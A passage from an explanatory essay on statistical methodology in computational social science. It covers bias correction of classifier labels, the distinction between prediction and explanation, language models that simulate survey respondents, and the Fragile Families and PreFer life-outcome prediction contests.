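The threat posts show why this works. Suppose that experts label 2,000 of the 100,000 posts, so each post has a 2% chance of selection, and that the classifier has flagged a harmless post, giving it a label of 1 instead of 0. If the post is outside the sample, it keeps the value 1. If it is in the sample, the correction is (0 − 1) / 0.02 = −50, and its new value is −49. That value makes no sense as a label for a single post, but the average over all the samples that the researcher might have drawn is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−49) = 0, the correct label. The average is correct for every post, however bad the classifier is, because the researcher chose the 2% and knows it exactly.

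Estimating the share of threats takes one subtraction. The classifier flags 5.85% of all posts. In the sample, it flags on average 4.85 percentage points more than the experts do, so the corrected estimate is 1%. The method doesn't need estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It also works for regressions, because it allows the classifier to make more mistakes on some kinds of post than on others.

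This plain version is close to prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. In a regression, the method first estimates the result from the model's labels, then uses the sample to measure how far those labels have distorted it. Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), also trains a second, simpler program on the experts' labels. This program uses the model's label and the study's other variables to predict what an expert would decide, and its prediction replaces the model's label in steps 3 and 4. To avoid circularity, the researcher splits the data into parts and makes the predictions for each part with a program trained on the others.

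In the threat example, the second program would learn that a flagged post has about a 15% chance of being a threat and an unflagged one about a 0.1% chance. These are much better guesses than 1 and 0, and they make the estimate more precise. With 2,000 expert labels, the typical error would be about 0.49 percentage points for the plain method, 0.21 with the extra step, and 0.22 if we ignored the classifier and counted the threats in the sample. The plain method is worse than using no classifier because about 100 false alarms in the sample each produce a correction of −50. Later versions of prediction-powered inference reduce this problem by giving poor predictions less weight.

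A classifier built to find rare cases is more useful here if it helps choose which texts the experts read. Design-based supervised learning allows texts to have different chances of selection, as long as the researcher knows those chances. If the experts read 800 of the flagged posts and 1,200 of the others, the typical error falls to about 0.12 points with the same amount of reading.

### How well do the corrections work?

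In 18 labelling tasks from social science, *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* found that design-based supervised learning had little bias and that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The method is designed to put these two properties ahead of keeping the typical error as small as possible. The paper states that the method is not meant for people who need a correct label for each document, so it would not suit a security team.

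Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, tested how closely the two methods matched a regression that used expert labels for every text. They used four data sets and labels from four models. On average, both methods came closer than a regression on the small expert sample alone, and design-based supervised learning came closest. On a data set about misinformation, however, it did worse than both the other method and the expert-only regression at every sample size. The researchers ruled out several explanations but could not find the cause. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, and a researcher with a small budget may not be able to afford that many.

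*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on news sentences, online comments and reports of protest events. With a few hundred human labels, design-based supervised learning had a smaller typical error than the human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and data set. The plain correction, applied to ordinary yes-or-no labels, showed the same weakness as in the threat example. It did worse than the human labels alone for every model on the comments and the protest reports, though the difference on the protest reports was tiny.

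Wang and Li also found that an easy change, using the model's probabilities instead of its labels, reduced the typical error by 3–21% with the plain correction and by 1–4% with design-based supervised learning. Labels discard information about uncertainty, because an item with a 55% probability of belonging to a category gets the same label as one with a 99% probability.

The corrections did not always reduce the error. On the protest reports, the uncorrected labels from all three models had a smaller typical error than the corrected ones. A correction removes bias but adds noise from the small sample of human labels, and when a model makes few systematic mistakes, the noise can add more error than the bias did. But on the news sentences, the uncorrected probabilities from one model had a typical error of 16.8 percentage points, against 12.4 for the human labels alone. A researcher needs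 some human labels to tell which situation applies.

Baumann and colleagues were more pessimistic about the corrections. In their tests, design-based supervised learning and a related method greatly reduced false discoveries, but they missed far more real differences than a simple mixture of human and model labels did, with miss rates up to 60 percentage points higher. With 1,000 human labels, the best strategy on average was to use only those labels, and even that led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time.

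The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues, like Wang and Li, measured how far an estimate was from its target, while Baumann and colleagues counted yes-or-no verdicts on statistical significance. A method can produce closer estimates and still miss real differences if its uncertainty is large and accurately reported. For a researcher who wants to know the size of an effect, distance from the target seems the better measure, and the corrections usually reduce it.

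All of these tests treat the human labels as correct. But human coders disagree, and if they share a bias, the correction will reproduce it. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes adding a second correction. Two ordinary coders label a random sample of the texts, and an expert then decides the correct labels for a random part of that sample. The researcher uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels to correct the model's. In simulations and in tests on comments from Wikipedia talk pages, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's decisions, provided the coders' labels contained some useful information.

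The expert has to see some of the cases on which the coders agree. Many projects send only the disagreements to an expert, which saves time but leaves no way to detect a mistake that both coders make. Even when the expert sees both kinds of case, the method can only estimate what the expert would have decided about every text. If the expert's rules count an obvious joke between friends as a threat, the corrected share of threats will include such jokes.

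## Is this the same as the choice between prediction and explanation?

The two contrasts overlap but are not identical. Wallach treats studying the haystack as explanation, but estimating a proportion does not by itself explain anything. Many predictions also concern whole populations, such as a forecast of turnout at the next election.

### Description, prediction and causal inference

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) sorts the scientific uses of data into three tasks. Description summarises some feature of the world, such as the share of people in a health database who have diabetes. Prediction uses some features to work out others, such as using measurements taken on admission to identify which intensive-care patients are likely to die within a week. Counterfactual prediction estimates what would happen if the world were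 different, such as how many people would die if everybody had screening for colorectal cancer. Causal inference, or working out the effect of one thing on another, depends on counterfactual prediction.

Prediction in this sense need not be about the future. A classifier that flags a letter as being about health care is predicting what a careful reader would decide. Each of the three tasks can also concern either one item or a whole set, as the congressional office's mail shows:

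| Task | One letter | All the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What is this letter about? | What share of this year's letters are about health care? |
| Prediction | Will this person write again? | How many letters will arrive next month? |
| Causal inference | Did a newspaper campaign make this person write? | How many extra letters did the campaign produce? |

People looking for needles ask the first two questions in the middle column. Social scientists ask all three in the right-hand column, often in the same study, which may be why Wallach treated describing and explaining as one goal.

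Even "explanation" is a loose name for the bottom row. Hernán and colleagues call it somewhat misleading, because a researcher can measure an effect without explaining it. A randomised trial may show that a drug saves lives even if nobody knows how it works. Wallach's experiment in North Carolina did not show whether managers who heard that other counties had complied felt embarrassed or reassured.

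The tasks also need different kinds of knowledge. Suppose a researcher wants to predict infant deaths from records of pregnancies. Experts choose the outcome and the possible inputs, and a program can then do the rest, because it can test its predictions on held-back records. Estimating how much smoking in pregnancy raises the risk is harder. Women who smoke may also drink more or get less prenatal care, so the researcher has to adjust for those differences.

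Adjusting for everything that predicts death would be a mistake. Birthweight is strongly related to both smoking and infant death, so a program that selects variables by their associations may well include it. But smoking lowers birthweight. Among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than the others, probably because the others are more often small for a more dangerous reason. Adjusting for birthweight can therefore make smoking appear to protect small babies.

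Testing on held-back records cannot reveal this mistake, because no record shows what would have happened to the same baby if the mother had not smoked. This is one reason the common task method suits prediction so well. Hernán and colleagues allow an exception for systems with known rules. A program that plays Go can try any move and see what follows, so predicting well is the same as knowing the effects of its moves. Few social systems have known rules like those of Go.

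### Why the true model may not predict best

Researchers often assume that a model that explains an outcome well will also predict it well. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows why this can be false even when the explanation is correct. Suppose that a researcher uses a sample to estimate a formula, then uses the formula to predict the outcome for a new person. The expected prediction error is the average squared gap between the prediction and the actual outcome, over all the samples that the researcher might have drawn. It has three parts:

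> expected prediction error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation that would remain even with a perfect formula. Bias is the gap between the formula's average prediction across samples and the true average outcome for people with the same characteristics. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. A researcher testing a theory mainly wants to remove bias, because the formula is supposed to represent how the world works. A researcher who only needs predictions wants the smallest total error, and will accept some bias in exchange for less variance.

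Suppose a school predicts pupils' test marks from last year's mark and hours of sleep. Each extra hour of sleep raises a pupil's mark by one. Sleep varies between pupils with a standard deviation of one hour and is unrelated to last year's mark. Everything else that affects the test mark is noise with a standard deviation of 10 marks, or a variance of 100.

With data on 25 pupils, the standard error of the estimated effect of sleep is 10/√25 = 2 marks. The true effect is 1 mark, but the school could easily get an estimate of −1 or 3. For a pupil who had an average mark last year and sleeps an hour longer than average, including sleep in the formula adds 2² = 4 to the expected squared error of the prediction, because the effect of sleep is uncertain. Leaving sleep out makes the prediction one mark too low on average, which adds 1² = 1. Either way, estimating the average mark adds 100/25 =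 4.

| | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pupils, sleep included | 100 | 0 | 8 | 108 |
| 25 pupils, sleep left out | 100 | 1 | 4 | 105 |
| 400 pupils, sleep included | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 100.5 |
| 400 pupils, sleep left out | 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 101.25 |

With 25 pupils, the formula that ignores a real cause predicts better. With 400 the true formula wins, and the two tie at 100. In general, dropping one variable improves predictions on average when

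> σ² > β² × S

where σ² is the variance of the noise, β is the variable's true effect, and S measures how much the variable varies independently of the others (the sum of squares of the part that they cannot predict). With 25 pupils, σ² is 100 and β² × S is 1 × 25. Leaving out a true cause therefore helps when data are noisy or scarce, when the effect is small, or when the variable largely repeats another. If sleep had a correlation of 0.8 with last year's mark, S would be only 36% as large, and the shorter formula would predict better for any sample of up to 277 pupils.

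A school would be right to drop sleep for this reason, but wrong to conclude that sleep doesn't matter. Vowels (2021), in *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*, argues that psychologists often make this kind of mistake by interpreting predictive models as causal. Vowels expects models that reflect reality to predict well, but warns that models that predict well may not reflect reality. Shmueli's result suggests that even models that reflect reality need enough data to predict well.

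The arithmetic also shows why describing a population and estimating an effect seem to belong together. Small systematic errors matter for both, though someone looking for individual cases can often ignore them. For one pupil, noise makes up 100 of the 105 points of error, so a bias of one mark hardly matters. But if the school uses the shorter formula to estimate the average mark of all the pupils who sleep an extra hour, the noise largely cancels out and the bias remains. This is the same problem as the threat detector's false alarms.

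Statisticians distinguished between individuals and populations long before Hopkins and King. Shmueli quotes a 1977 textbook in which Kendall and Stuart write that statistics is concerned with how many men are forgers, not with whether a particular man is one. Shmueli presents this as an example of statisticians who thought prediction unacademic. But counting forgers doesn't explain forgery either. It is description, which Shmueli treats as a third kind of modelling with its own standards.

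### When a prediction is enough

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue in *Prediction Policy Problems* that many policy decisions need only a prediction, even though policymakers usually want to know what will happen if they act, which sounds like a causal question. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, but someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is.

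They express the difference in one equation. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff:

> dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀

The first term on the right is the direct benefit of the decision, which depends on Y. The second term is the benefit that comes from changing Y. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the first term remains, which the decision-maker has to predict Y to work out. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so the first term is zero and any benefit depends on whether dancing changes the weather.

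Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so it is worthwhile only for patients who live long enough to benefit. Using insurance claims from before surgery, they trained a program on 65,395 patients to predict the risk of death and tested it on another 32,695. Of all patients, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the 10% the program rated most at risk, about 24% died in that period. They estimated that giving those patients' operations to other eligible patients of average risk would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year, which together cost $158 million.

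It would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 people who would have survived the year, and they make up most of the patients it flags. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to wait for a new hip, which we can't learn by predicting mortality.

The example works because Kleinberg and colleagues could treat the surgery as an umbrella. They excluded deaths in the first month, which the operation might have caused, and took its medical benefits as known. Hernán and colleagues are more sceptical about basing decisions on predictions, and their examples lack these features. A previous stay in hospital helps to predict which heart-failure patients will die, but this does not mean that refusing to admit patients would save lives. Similarly, a program that identifies the sickest patients does not show whether a transplant would help them more than drugs would.

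Causal questions can arise even when a decision seems to need only a prediction, as with whether to carry an umbrella. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial needs to predict whether the defendant would commit a crime if released. But the records show this only for defendants whom judges released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that an algorithm could cut crime without jailing more people, or jail fewer people without more crime. They concluded, however, that achieving these gains depends partly on unbiased estimates of what would have happened under different decisions.

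Using a predictive model can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die early, and a hospital stops treating them. They will then die early, so the model will still look accurate, even if treatment would have helped. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that hospitals should therefore judge a model mainly by how it changes treatment and what happens to patients. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) makes a similar case for government, where introducing a predictive system is a change of policy. Evaluators should compare its results with those of the decisions officials would have made without it.

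### A case for doing both

Social scientists have usually asked whether one coefficient in a model is statistically significant and has the sign a theory predicts. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) think social scientists should also ask how well the theory predicts outcomes, and computer scientists should pay more attention to whether a prediction answers a question that matters.

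An accuracy figure isn't enough on its own, because it depends on choices that readers may not notice. Hofman and colleagues took all the Twitter posts from February 2015 that linked to the 100 most popular websites, and used one simple model to predict how widely each would spread. A researcher could call the model extremely accurate by testing it on part of the data and measuring how well it separated successful posts from the rest. Another researcher, measuring how much of the variation in spread the model accounted for across all the data, would report that 60% remained unexplained. Some researchers also watch a post spread for a while before predicting its final reach. This gives much better predictions, but it detects success early instead of explaining it.

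Poor accuracy can be informative too. If success depends mostly on skill, somebody who could measure skill could predict success almost perfectly. If it depends mostly on luck, even the best possible predictor will do badly, and nobody should be very confident in an explanation of why one song became a hit. Researchers rarely know how accurate the best possible predictor would be, but the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children's lives turned out, gave some evidence about one case.

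In 2021 Hofman, Watts and other colleagues set out a scheme with four kinds of research, in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*. One dimension is whether the work focuses on particular causes or on predicting outcomes. The other is whether it concerns the situation in the data or one that has changed, perhaps because somebody intervened. Research on voting could fall into any of the four:

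| | Same situation | Changed situation |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on particular causes or features | **Descriptive:** Do older people vote more often? | **Explanatory:** How much does a reminder letter raise turnout? |
| Focus on outcomes | **Predictive:** Who will vote next time if nothing changes? | **Integrative:** What will turnout be in each district if the state sends text messages instead? |

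Integrative modelling is the least common. *two cultures* (2024), a blog post on these debates, quotes the paper's distinction between data that are merely new and data from a situation that has changed. A program trained on past elections may predict the next one well and still fail when a state tries something new. Cox raised the same objection to Breiman. An experiment on reminder letters tests the effect of a change, but the letters may explain very little of why some people vote and others don't. An integrative study would try to predict results in places and conditions that neither the program nor the experiment had covered.

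Hofman's group made three suggestions, according to a summary from Watts's own laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers could test models in new domains or alternate between predictive and explanatory work. They could label each study with its place in the scheme. Each side could also adopt the other's safeguards, so that people building predictive models register their plans in advance and people testing explanations compete on a common task.

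*Explanation, Prediction, And Causality* argues that it is fair to hold social scientists to the accuracy of the predictions their causal claims imply, even if they have no interest in forecasting. For example, if reminder letters raise turnout by five points, a new town that sends them should see a similar rise. This argument seems right for claims about the size of an effect, but it is harder to apply to theories about how something happens. Shmueli points out that Darwin's theory of evolution was a great advance although nobody could test its predictive accuracy, while Ptolemy's astronomy guided ships for centuries although it wrongly puts the Earth at the centre of the universe.

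Breznau (2022), in *Integrating Computer Prediction Methods in Social Science*, questioned whether prediction can serve the goals of most social scientists, but judged the recommendations sound. The sociologist Pardo-Guerra (2026) is more doubtful in the essay *Machine Demons*. In Pardo-Guerra's view, researchers describe the regularities that machine learning finds as if they were causes. A model may predict imprisonment from the characteristics of a neighbourhood without showing how the neighbourhood produces it. Pardo-Guerra adds that social categories are unstable, so more data and computing power will not make society as predictable as a planet's orbit. This is a reason to expect many models to fail when conditions change, but it doesn't rule out integrative modelling, which is meant to expose such failures.

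### Language models that predict people

The distinction between predicting and explaining has become more pressing because recent language models can predict what people will do without anyone having proposed a theory. The best-known example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in Nature in 2025. They further trained an open language model, Llama 3.1, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data was left out of training better than psychologists' models did. It also did well on some experiments with a new story or structure, so it went a little way towards the bottom right of Hofman's table.

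Critics object that a model can match people's choices without making them the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist, and colleagues gave Centaur a test of short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, but Centaur repeated as many as 256. A theory of memory ought to explain why people stop at about seven. Centaur's many billions of numerical settings don't explain that limit or the choices it predicts correctly.

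A model like this can still help people find explanations. Binz's team studied an experiment in which people chose between products using experts' ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simple rule did not, and used them to improve the rule until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The improved rule is an explanation that psychologists can test without Centaur. Shmueli had recommended this use of prediction in 2010, because an accurate model, even an opaque one, shows how much a theory leaves unexplained.

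Other researchers ask language models to answer surveys in place of people. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real Americans, including their age, race and party, and found that its answers about how they had voted closely matched the real ones. These researchers usually want to describe a population, so checking individual answers may be the wrong test. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate social and political groups as if it were various respondents to a national survey. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but individual ratings varied less from person to person than in the real survey. Almost half of the relationships between people's characteristics and their ratings differed significantly from the real ones, and about a third of these differing relationships pointed the opposite way. The same prompt also gave different results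 three months later.

Julien Boelaert and colleagues (2025) also found that models' answers to each opinion poll question varied too little and were biased, and that the direction of the bias changed unpredictably from topic to topic. A researcher who has checked a model on questions about immigration therefore can't assume that it will be biased in the same direction on questions about religion. These studies used models that are now old, and stronger ones may come closer to the averages, and perhaps to the relationships.

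A simulated survey response is a prediction of a real response, which is itself imperfect evidence of what somebody thinks. Better accuracy would not make that prediction a measurement. A simulated response lacks construct validity, meaning it does not capture the concept it is supposed to measure, unless something ties it to what people now think. Real answers to some of the same questions can provide that tie, much as a random sample of expert labels does for a classifier. Without them, a model trained on last year's text may miss a change of opinion, which surveys are often meant to detect.

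Predicting the results of experiments is a harder test, because it involves the effects of an intervention. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments in the United States. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones, and the match was no worse for studies that had not been published when the model was trained. These predictions could help a researcher choose which messages to test on real people. But a researcher cannot tell from the simulations why one message worked better than another, so they give little guidance about when the pattern will not hold.

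## What happened when both fields tried to predict people's lives?

Two large contests asked for predictions over several years, such as how well a child would be doing at school at 15 or whether somebody would have a baby. By contrast, people answer a survey question or make a choice in an experiment within minutes. Sociologists led both contests, and researchers from both fields entered. The organisers borrowed the common task method from speech recognition.

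### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows thousands of children born in large US cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents when the child was born and returned at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They later added interviews with teachers and the children, reading and vocabulary tests, and notes on the home and neighbourhood. By 2020 researchers had used the data in more than 750 journal articles.

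In early 2017 the study's staff had collected the age-15 data but had not released it, so nobody outside the study could have seen the answers. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe the contest they ran during this gap to predict six outcomes at age 15. The outcomes were the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's grit (perseverance), whether the household had been evicted, its material hardship (such as going hungry or struggling to pay bills), whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training.

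Each team received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and the six outcomes for half of the families. The teams had to predict the outcomes for the other half. The organisers used some of those outcomes for a public leaderboard and kept the rest as a holdout set until the contest ended. The organisers received 457 applications and valid predictions from 160 teams, many of which used machine-learning methods that are unusual in social science.

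The organisers scored each team by the average squared gap between prediction and truth, then converted this into R². This measure compares a team's errors with those of somebody who knows nothing about the individual families and predicts the training data's average for all of them:

> R² = 1 − (sum of the team's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

Suppose the average GPA is 3.0, and two children in the holdout set have GPAs of 2.0 and 4.0. Predicting 3.0 for both gives a squared error of 1 for each child, a total of 2. A team that predicts 2.5 and 3.5 has a squared error of 0.25 for each child, a total of 0.5, so its R² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the average for every child scores 0, and less accurate predictions than that get a negative score.

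The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, even the higher scores correspond to small reductions in the typical error. With an R² of 0.19, the typical error is √0.81, or 90%, of what it would be with no information about the child. If GPAs have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, using thousands of variables reduces the typical error from 0.70 to 0.63 points.

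The organisers also built a simple benchmark, a regression on four variables that a domain researcher picked. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. The benchmark did only slightly worse than the best of the 160 submissions, and better than many of them.

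The teams used very different techniques but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth, so combining submissions hardly improved accuracy. All the teams predicted many children's GPAs accurately and a few badly. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. The hardest families to predict were those whose outcomes were far from the average, including most of those that had experienced an eviction or a job loss, which are the families an agency offering help would most want to find.

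Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, they used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a regression on a single variable was 0.01. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. On the five outcomes also used in the Challenge, their models did about as well as the winners, so poor modelling probably does not explain the low accuracy.

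The most predictable outcomes were mostly physical characteristics, such as height and weight, or things that tend to persist, such as household income and whether the parents were married to each other. A single earlier variable predicted income as well as the full procedure did, with an R² of 0.53. Scales that combine several survey questions were somewhat easier to predict than other outcomes, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02. Cantrell and colleagues expected this, because accidents that affect one answer partly cancel out in an average.

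### Asking the families

Some of the Challenge's organisers then interviewed some of the families. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. The researchers concentrated on GPA and deliberately chose many children whose GPAs were far above or below the prediction of the Challenge's best model. Like the ethnographers in Small's account, they picked unusual cases for what they might learn from them. The main interviewer did not know how each child had done, to avoid steering the conversation towards an explanation.

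Bella had a happy childhood with married parents in steady jobs. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. Charles attended an online school and usually did well, working in the family dining room. In the term the survey asked about, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted a GPA of 3.15, but he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

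Both of these changes came after age 9, when the predictors stopped. In other cases the relevant facts dated from before then, but the survey missed them. Lola's predicted GPA was 3.04, but her actual GPA was 3.75. When she was small and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning. Hennessey's predicted GPA was 2.71, but her actual GPA was 1.25. At age 9 she described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four answers. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house, but the model could not distinguish her from other children who gave the same answer.

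Lundberg and colleagues use these stories to illustrate a general formula:

> expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Children who were identical on all 12,942 variables would still have different GPAs, and the best prediction for each of them would be the group's average. Irreducible error is the spread of the children around that average. Learning error is the gap between the average and the model's prediction. In the earlier example of the school and its pupils' test marks, noise was the irreducible error, and bias² and variance together made up the learning error.

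Adding families reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Adding variables reduces irreducible error, since fewer children look identical, but it can make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables were a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and let them interact only in pairs, the program would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from the Challenge's 2,121 families.

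The interviews did not suggest a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better. They are weaker evidence about causes, because almost any life story contains something that could explain bad grades, and other children may have lost a parent and kept their grades up. Lundberg and colleagues write only that such events may have caused the surprising results. With 40 families, the researchers cannot show how much of the total error comes from each source.

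### Who will have a child?

A few thousand families is a small number for machine learning, so the Challenge could not rule out a lack of data as the explanation. A Dutch contest in 2024, Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands (PreFer), was a much better test. Entrants used information up to the end of 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. The organisers wanted the best possible prediction for everyone so that they could measure how much anybody knows about why people have children. But they explain in PreFer's *For general audience and media* that they "are not interested in individual outcomes".

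They provided two kinds of data. One was the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households every year about health, work, relationships, values and plans for children. The other was the government's population registers, which record addresses, incomes, jobs, education and family ties for the whole country. The registers also link people to their neighbours, colleagues and classmates, but don't record what people want.

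Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, report the results. They ranked entries by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number:

> F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Valid entries | 69 | 11 |
| People with known outcomes in the training data | 987 | about 4 million |
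| Share who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Best entry: sensitivity | 66% | 64% |
| Best entry: precision | 91% | 55% |
| Best entry: F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Best entry: R² | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| F1 using only basic demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1 using only stated plans for children | 0.64 | no data |

These scores are much better than the Challenge's, though the period was shorter, and they are still moderate. The best register entry was right about 87% of people, but predicting no children for anyone would have been right about 85%.

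The survey's lead is partly due to the outcome being more common in its data, which tends to raise F1. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey entry scored between 0.63 and 0.68, still no worse than the register entry. When they used both entries to predict outcomes for the same people, the survey entry made smaller errors. For this task, a survey of about a thousand people was therefore at least as useful as four million official records.

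Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they expected to have more children and how soon they hoped to have the next one. A regression on these two answers alone did at least as well as 62% of the entries. When the researchers removed everything about such plans from the winning program, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65.

They then retrained the best programs on samples of different sizes. A register sample as small as the survey's gave an F1 of 0.50, and adding people beyond about 100,000 improved it only marginally. With the survey, the gains tailed off at around 1,000 people, although the largest sample had only 1,688. In *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, Sivak and Stulp (2026) conclude that a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main reason for modest accuracy. The evidence supports this, but feeding the register program's predictions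 into the survey program raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68, and part of that gain appeared only when the register program had learned from all four million people.

### Why were the predictions weak?

Social scientists had published hundreds of articles using the Fragile Families data, yet nobody could use the data to predict the lives of the children in the study well. Salganik and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. Researchers may understand much less about children's lives than they thought. Prediction may be a poor test of understanding, since a careful description of the wealth gap between Black and white Americans is knowledge even if it cannot predict one person's wealth. Or existing knowledge may be correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why lives would be hard to predict, like the theories that explain why weather forecasts fail.

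Other researchers put more of the blame on data and methods. Yan and Rahal reply to the interview study in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024), arguing that researchers can only call an outcome unpredictable from the information available, not unpredictable in itself. Lundberg's group would probably accept much of this, since they define irreducible error relative to a particular set of variables and say that a different set would change it. The Dutch results also show how much a single good variable can matter.

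Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, suspect that conventional methods do badly partly because they ignore the order in which things happen to people. So they write each life event as a short text record and train a large language model on the records. In PreFer, two teams tried similar ideas on the registers. One trained a model from scratch on sequences of life events, and the other adapted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read a three-page "book of life" about each person. Both scored 0.57, just behind the winner's 0.59. The second team credited its score mainly to a conventional program's prediction, which it had included in the text. But that team had limited computing time and used a model that is now old, so its result is a weak test of what current language models could do.

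Chance must also account for some of the failure. PreFer's organisers could estimate part of its effect because doctors know roughly how likely conception is in any given month. They simulated people whose births depended only on age, partnership, plans for children and chance. Chance determined how quickly a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. They then fitted a model using all the information about these people except the chance outcomes. For the survey, its F1 was 0.94 if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned.

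The best survey entry was 0.24 short of a perfect score. On these figures, the biology of reproduction alone would explain 0.06 to 0.14 of that gap, or roughly a quarter to a little over half. Missing information, imperfect methods and other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner, would explain the rest. Sivak and colleagues think their ceiling is probably too high, because their simulated couples never change their minds or delay. They also note that some of what they count as luck may have genetic or environmental causes, and so be predictable in principle.

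For births, all three explanations are partly right, though a small sample has the least support. For a teenager's grades, researchers don't know how much each explanation matters. No biological process sets the odds of moving to the basement, so they cannot simulate a ceiling on predictive accuracy as they can for births.

### What each field gained

Both contests gave methods researchers a demanding test on data that domain researchers had spent years collecting. Complex methods performed disappointingly, and other studies have found similar results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites studies in which predictors that used only neighbourhood or district information, or a single variable, did about as well as much more elaborate ones. Salganik and colleagues therefore advise governments to compare any complex model with a simple one, and with human experts,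 before paying for it.

PreFer also showed how the two fields' skills can combine. The team that won with both data sets used ideas about fertility to choose its variables, 86 from the survey and about 100 from the registers, and gave them to standard decision-tree programs. Demographers had long argued about whether people's stated plans for children mean much, and the contest gave them evidence that the plans do. Since the registers are updated continually, researchers can repeat the contest to see whether births become more or less predictable.

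Each contest produced a joint paper with more than 100 authors. Five of the authors wrote the Challenge's paper, and entrants had agreed in advance to make their final code public. PreFer's *Special issue and community paper* set the rule, before the results were in, that everyone on a team with a working entry would be invited to be a co-author. The organisers also planned a special journal issue where teams could publish their own work.

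Sharing the data was harder. The Challenge's organisers removed genetic and geographic information to protect the families. In PreFer's survey phase, teams submitted their programs and the organisers ran them on the hidden data, at most five times per team. The register phase was much stricter. Only 12 teams took part, some through a summer school, and 26 of their 45 members could see the data. They worked in a secure system without internet access and had to book supercomputer time five days ahead. One team abandoned a plan to build a neural network from the social-network data and made its variables by hand. These rules were reasonable for records on a whole country, but they limited which methods the contest could test.

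### Why averages can still be right

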